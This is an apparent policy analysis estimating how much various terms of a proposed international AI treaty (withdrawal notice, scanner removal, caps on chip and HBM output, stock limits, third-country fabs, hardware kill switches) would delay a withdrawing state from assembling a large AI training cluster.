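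*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. States could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified how they regulate frontier AI. A state that lost its certification would lose its imports, whether or not it cooperated. This would be a serious penalty for a country without its own fabs, but would matter much less to China, which can make its own processors and is short mainly of memory.

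The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040, takes a very different approach. Its recommended policy, Plan A, would let computing capacity keep growing during the delay. *Five Counterintuitive Insights From Plan A*, by one of the scenario's authors, argues that this growth is good while states cooperate, provided they take steps in advance that would make computing power easier to control if the deal broke down. Those steps include kill switches held by the rival and data centres in third countries, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

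The steps might fail. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* says total computing capacity in the scenario grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, and warns that this capacity would greatly speed up AI development if the deal collapsed. The same problem applies to chip factories, since those able to support such growth would produce a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents almost at once. Destroying the data centres would therefore delay breakout only slightly unless the deal also dealt with the factories.

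### Notice and removal

A year's notice would add up to 12 months to the warning time if the state kept inspectors in its fabs throughout, but nothing if it sent them home on the first day. Among existing treaties, the Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days' notice and the Outer Space Treaty requires a year, according to Scher and colleagues.

The closest model is Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which supplied much of the draft's wording. It requires a withdrawing state to give the other members and the UN Security Council three months' notice and to state the extraordinary events that prompted its decision. The state itself judges whether those events justify leaving. To close the loophole that North Korea used, an AI treaty could provide that a suspended notice lapses and that a later withdrawal requires the full notice period again.

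Removing chipmaking equipment would delay a breakout far more than requiring notice of withdrawal, if the state carried out the removal. A country that had given up its advanced scanners would need years to replace them, and perhaps a decade or more if it had also lost its chips and the rest of the supply chain. There is some precedent for dismantling factories under inspection, though it comes from countries that wanted to stay in their treaty. Scher and colleagues note that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have declared 97 production facilities and verifiably destroyed most of them.

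The duty is also very broad. The draft counts any chip made on a 28 nm or finer process as advanced, so a state that left would apparently also have to give up the factories that make chips for its cars and phones. China would have to ship out or disable 343 immersion scanners, by Brown and Khan's count, at nearly one a day. Few governments would do that to leave a treaty properly, so a state that wanted out for ordinary political reasons might break the rules because the lawful route would wreck its economy.

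The voting rules are also a problem. The council must approve by consensus where the tools go, and the draft's articles on governance and withdrawal don't suspend the vote of a council member that has given notice. China could therefore veto every proposed destination for its own scanners and spend the year arguing. It would still have to disable the tools if it could not move them, but the dispute would give it an excuse to delay.

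Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their removal duty goes beyond anything they readily found in earlier withdrawal clauses, and that sanctions did not stop North Korea. One of the drafters has also said they don't have much confidence in these terms, because the team has no special expertise in withdrawal and expects states to negotiate heavily over it.

Exit terms still do some good if the withdrawing state refuses to follow them. If the treaty required the first scanners to be out of service within 30 days of notice, a state that kept them running past the deadline would reveal its intentions. Other governments could agree in advance to cut off supplies at that point, which would save them months of debate about those intentions.

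### The right to take equipment back

Nuclear suppliers have tried to attach exit terms to the equipment they sell. In September 2009 the Security Council adopted Resolution 1887, which encourages countries that export nuclear material and equipment to make buyers agree to return it on demand if they end their inspection agreement or the IAEA's board finds them in breach of it. The resolution also urges suppliers to require that inspections of the supplied items continue after such an agreement ends.

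The resolution only makes recommendations, so suppliers may ignore them. US law is stricter. Since 1978 it has required a right of return in most civilian nuclear trade agreements, but it exempts those with the recognised nuclear-weapon states, including China. If chip suppliers copied that exemption, the rule would not apply to China, where they would need it most.

ASML could write a right of return into its sales contracts, or lease its scanners and keep ownership. Scanners would be easier to return than a used reactor because they aren't radioactive. But the withdrawing state would still guard the buildings that hold them. If it refused to return them, ASML could not send a crew to collect them, and the right would not delay breakout. The right would help ASML claim compensation from the state's assets abroad, but that might take years.

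Continued inspections have the same weakness but would be much easier for a state to accept. A country that left for reasons unrelated to AI might let inspectors stay at a few fabs in exchange for spare parts. That would distinguish it from a country planning a breakout, and no other exit term does so with so little burden on the country.

### Caps on output and caps on capacity

In the earlier worked example, a fab that already makes AI chips needs four months to supply a working cluster of 100,000 accelerators. If the treaty limited that fab to a fifth of its capacity for AI chips, it would make about 9,800 accelerators a month and could use the remaining capacity for phone chips made on the same process. On withdrawal it could switch all its wafers to AI chips, but the extra chips would take six months to get through the fab and packaging. By then it would have about 59,000 accelerators,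 and it could finish the rest in less than a month. With two months for installation, the cluster would be ready about nine months after withdrawal, five months later than without the cap.

A cap on the machines would add more time. If the fab owned only enough machines to make 9,800 accelerators a month, it would need about ten months to make 100,000 and would have a cluster after 12 months. The MIRI draft is meant to prevent excess capacity, but it would limit the number of AI chips produced and leave the spare machines in place. A cap on the machines, however, would also reduce the supply of phone chips.

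The cap also has to allow for replacing old chips, and that allowance may be generous. If a state owns S H100-equivalents and each lasts L months, it must make S / L a month to keep its stock steady. At that rate, a new cluster of size N takes

N × L / S

months to produce. With China's stock of 1.78 million and chips that last five years, 100,000 would take a little over three months. The American stock of 14.5 million would allow the same number in 12 days. To stretch production to a year, the treaty would have to let China's stock shrink to about 500,000, less than a third of what it has.

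That is a heavy burden on hospitals, companies and other lawful users of existing AI. Making chips last longer would ease it. A stock of a million chips that last ten years would need 100,000 replacements a year, the same as a stock of 500,000 that last five. The draft's ban on better chips would help, since operators would have less reason to replace old ones early.

Capping HBM looks more promising than capping processors. Phones and cars don't use it, so a limit would fall almost entirely on AI accelerators and a few other specialised chips. If the state had no stored HBM and could make a million stacks a year, it would need nearly 14 months to make the 1.14 million in the example. The AI-chip fab would then take about 16 months, rather than four months, to supply a working cluster. Expanding memory production after withdrawal would probably take more than a year. The state could stretch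 its supply by using shorter stacks, but this would slow training somewhat.

A cap of one million HBM stacks a year would still allow about 87,500 accelerators for lawful use. China's HBM output appears to be below that cap now, so the best time to agree on it is before CXMT's production grows.

### Limits on stocks and spare parts

Caps on new production do little to lengthen breakout if the state can draw on a stockpile of processor dies or HBM, which could save it five to seven months by the earlier estimates.

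A treaty could limit each stock of parts to a few weeks' supply and have inspectors count it. Memory makers could also keep their reserves in another country and deliver only what the packaging lines needed that month. Either arrangement would still work after withdrawal, because the state would not have the extra parts.

A fab could easily cheat by labelling good dies as rejects and keeping them. In the worked example, the fab makes 140,000 good dies a month and discards 210,000 bad ones. If it diverted a tenth of the good dies this way, it would have the 286,000 it needs for a cluster after about 20 months. The MIRI draft treats broken AI chips as working ones until inspectors certify that they have been destroyed. If that rule covers unpackaged dies, which seems a fair reading, inspectors would have to monitor rejected dies as closely as shipped ones.

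Storing spare scanner parts abroad instead of at the fab would not delay the first cluster, but it could reduce later production. With 10 percent of scanners failing each month, each scanner lasts ten months on average, long enough to print about 10,000 wafers, which would supply roughly one cluster of 100,000 accelerators. Keeping a dozen critical parts abroad could therefore deprive the state of more than a million accelerators over time, if the rest of the fab and the memory supply kept up.

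Controls on new equipment work on the same long timescale. China imported about 179 of its roughly 270 NXT:1980i-type scanners in 2024 and 2025. A treaty that had stopped those imports at the end of 2023 would have left it with about 90 at most, still many times the number needed for a first cluster. The controls would have limited China's chip output in the years after a withdrawal much more than they would have delayed that first cluster.

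### Fabs in other countries

A state with no advanced fab on its territory could not convert one. Scher and colleagues mention, but do not adopt, the option of moving key AI infrastructure to third countries, where others could confiscate or destroy it if its owner left the treaty. If that infrastructure included the fabs, the state would have to build new ones before it could break out, which would probably take several years even with good tools and engineers.

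Plan A applies this idea to new data centres. American ones might be built in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that another country could destroy them without killing anyone or starting a world war. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman calls the proposal unrealistic because it treats the host countries as convenient sites when they have interests of their own. He expects host governments and equipment suppliers to bargain over sovereignty, access to technology and security guarantees.

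His objection is stronger for fabs than for data centres. A data centre needs land, power and a network connection, but a fab also needs thousands of trained workers and a steady supply of very pure chemicals. No government is likely to move a working fab abroad, but a treaty could require that new advanced capacity be built in a country with no AI ambitions of its own. Control would then depend largely on the host, as the Nexperia dispute showed, so the owner would have to trust the host not to seize the plant for reasons unrelated to the treaty.

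### Switches and licences on the chips

Scher and colleagues also describe two kinds of lock that they leave out of their withdrawal terms. American and Chinese officials could install kill switches in large chip clusters, so that either country could permanently shut off the other's clusters. Or every new AI chip could contain a hardware lock that needed regular approval from several countries, which would stop approving it if the chip's owner withdrew.

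The draft allows a weaker version. It lists, as a possible verification method, a remote switch that the Executive Council could use when it couldn't verify compliance. But the council needs consensus, so China could veto the shutdown of its own chips. Both a mutual switch and an expiring licence avoid this problem, because the United States could use a mutual switch alone and chips with an expiring licence stop working if nobody renews it.

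Both would mainly disable chips that already exist, which are the fastest route to a breakout. They would also slow a fab if the lock is part of the silicon. Every wafer in production on the day of withdrawal would become a locked chip, and the fab would need new masks and new wafers to make unlocked ones. In the worked example, a cluster that would have taken four months would take 11, the same as for a phone-chip line that needed no requalification.

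The state could shorten this by secretly designing the unlocked chip and making its masks before leaving the treaty. If engineers could remove the lock by changing only the upper wiring layers, they could also save many of the unfinished wafers. A software-only lock would barely slow them, since they could rewrite it. *5 Plan A Scenarios*, a list of alternatives to Plan A, proposes remote kill switches "enforced at the fabs" and notes that there are very few fabs to check, but this enforcement would work only until the state expelled the inspectors.

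Reliable locks don't exist yet. Relying on a 2024 study, Scher and colleagues estimate that it would take two to five years to develop good ones, and another year or two to fit them to chips already in use. But that estimate assumes an opponent who would face serious consequences if caught tampering. A state that had openly left the treaty would not mind being caught, and it could put its best engineers to work on defeating the locks without hiding the effort. Locks meant to slow a breakout would therefore need to be much stronger.

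With mutual switches, a state about to leave the treaty could shut off its rival's clusters first and expect to lose its own in return. Both countries would then depend on their fabs. The United States would lose about eight times as much computing power as China, but by the earlier estimates its Arizona fab could make processors four to thirty times as fast as Huawei could replace its chips. That should discourage China from leaving, though it might make leaving more tempting for an American government confident about memory and packaging.

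### How much each term would add

The delays below are estimates based on the worked example. They are for a cluster of 100,000 accelerators, with the memory line already running. "AI-chip fab" means a fab that already makes AI chips and would otherwise need four months.

| Term | What it slows | Estimated delay to the first cluster | If the state refuses to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring from fabrication onward | Nothing directly, but it can reveal preparations | None, though perhaps a few months' more warning | Ends when the inspectors leave |
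| Control of equipment transfers | Growth in capacity | None for an existing 7 nm fab, years for a state without one | Still works |
| Output capped at a fifth | Processor supply | 5 months for an AI-chip fab | Works until the extra wafers are finished |
| Tools capped at a fifth | Processor supply | 8 months for an AI-chip fab | Still works |
| No HBM stock, two million stacks a year | Memory supply | 5 months for an AI-chip fab | Still works |
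| No HBM stock, one million stacks a year | Memory supply | 12 months for an AI-chip fab | Still works |
| No stored dies | The first accelerators | 7 months for a phone-chip line with plenty of memory | Still works |
| Spare parts held abroad | Later production | None | Still works |
| Lock built into the silicon | The first unlocked accelerators | Up to 7 months for an AI-chip fab | Works if engineers can't bypass it |
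| Advanced fabs in third countries | Every stage in the fab | Several years | Works if the host country resists |
| 12 months' notice | The start of the breakout | Up to 12 months | No effect |
| Removal or disabling | Every stage | Several years, perhaps a decade | No effect |

These delays overlap because processors and memory are made at the same time, so the cluster has to wait only for the slower of the two. An AI-chip fab with a fifth of its tools would take about 12 months, and limiting memory to two million stacks a year would add nothing to that. Limiting it to one million would bring the total to 16 months. Negotiators should therefore find out which part the state is shortest of and restrict that one further, instead of spreading mild limits across every stage.

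Limits on production and stockpiles also have to be similarly strict. A tight cap on HBM production would do little to lengthen breakout if the state could keep a million stacks in a warehouse.

### Would states accept these terms?

The countries most able to break out are also best placed to refuse terms that would slow them down. Scher and colleagues expect that the permanent members of the Security Council and other powerful countries would join only if it suited their security and economic interests. A government that believed it might one day need AI for its defence would be reluctant to let a rival decide how many scanners it could own.

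The drafters answer that staying out would be worse. Members could keep using AI chips, while outsiders would struggle to get any and would risk having their AI projects disrupted. MIRI argues that a coalition that controlled advanced chips, fabs and cloud access could be effective even if some countries never joined. This is persuasive for most countries, but much less so for China, which already has 7 nm fabs and is building up the rest of its supply chain. A coalition without China would also lack limits on China's memory and stored dies, the terms that would help most.

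Equal treatment would be hard to define. If each country could only replace its existing chips, the United States would keep about eight times China's output while the treaty lasted, which China could reasonably call unfair. If both had the same cap, the United States would have to give up most of its stock, and American companies would fight that.

Even states that agreed on the limits would need a way to apply them. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes Plan A for having no decision procedures. The MIRI draft has them, but gives each founding member a veto over caps and equipment transfers. A founding member that was planning to leave could use its veto to block a cap set later, so it would be safer to write a numerical cap into the treaty.

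Terms that depend on foreign parts could also become less effective over time. A state that knows its scanners will fail without parts from ASML has a strong reason to learn to make them itself. Phenomenal World (2025), a political economy magazine, judges that American limits on AI chips were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. Chips are easier to substitute than lithography lenses, so the effect may be weaker for scanners. But a treaty might last for decades, which would give a determined toolmaker plenty of time to develop replacements.

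The draft's research restrictions might slow that work, though inspectors would find them hard to enforce. Scher and colleagues estimate that the main AI hardware companies employ about a million people, and suggest monitoring the companies instead of the individuals. It would probably help more to assure members of prompt servicing and a steady monthly supply of parts for as long as they obeyed the treaty, because their chipmakers would then have less reason to pay for inferior domestic substitutes. Using those supplies as leverage in ordinary trade disputes would undo that benefit.
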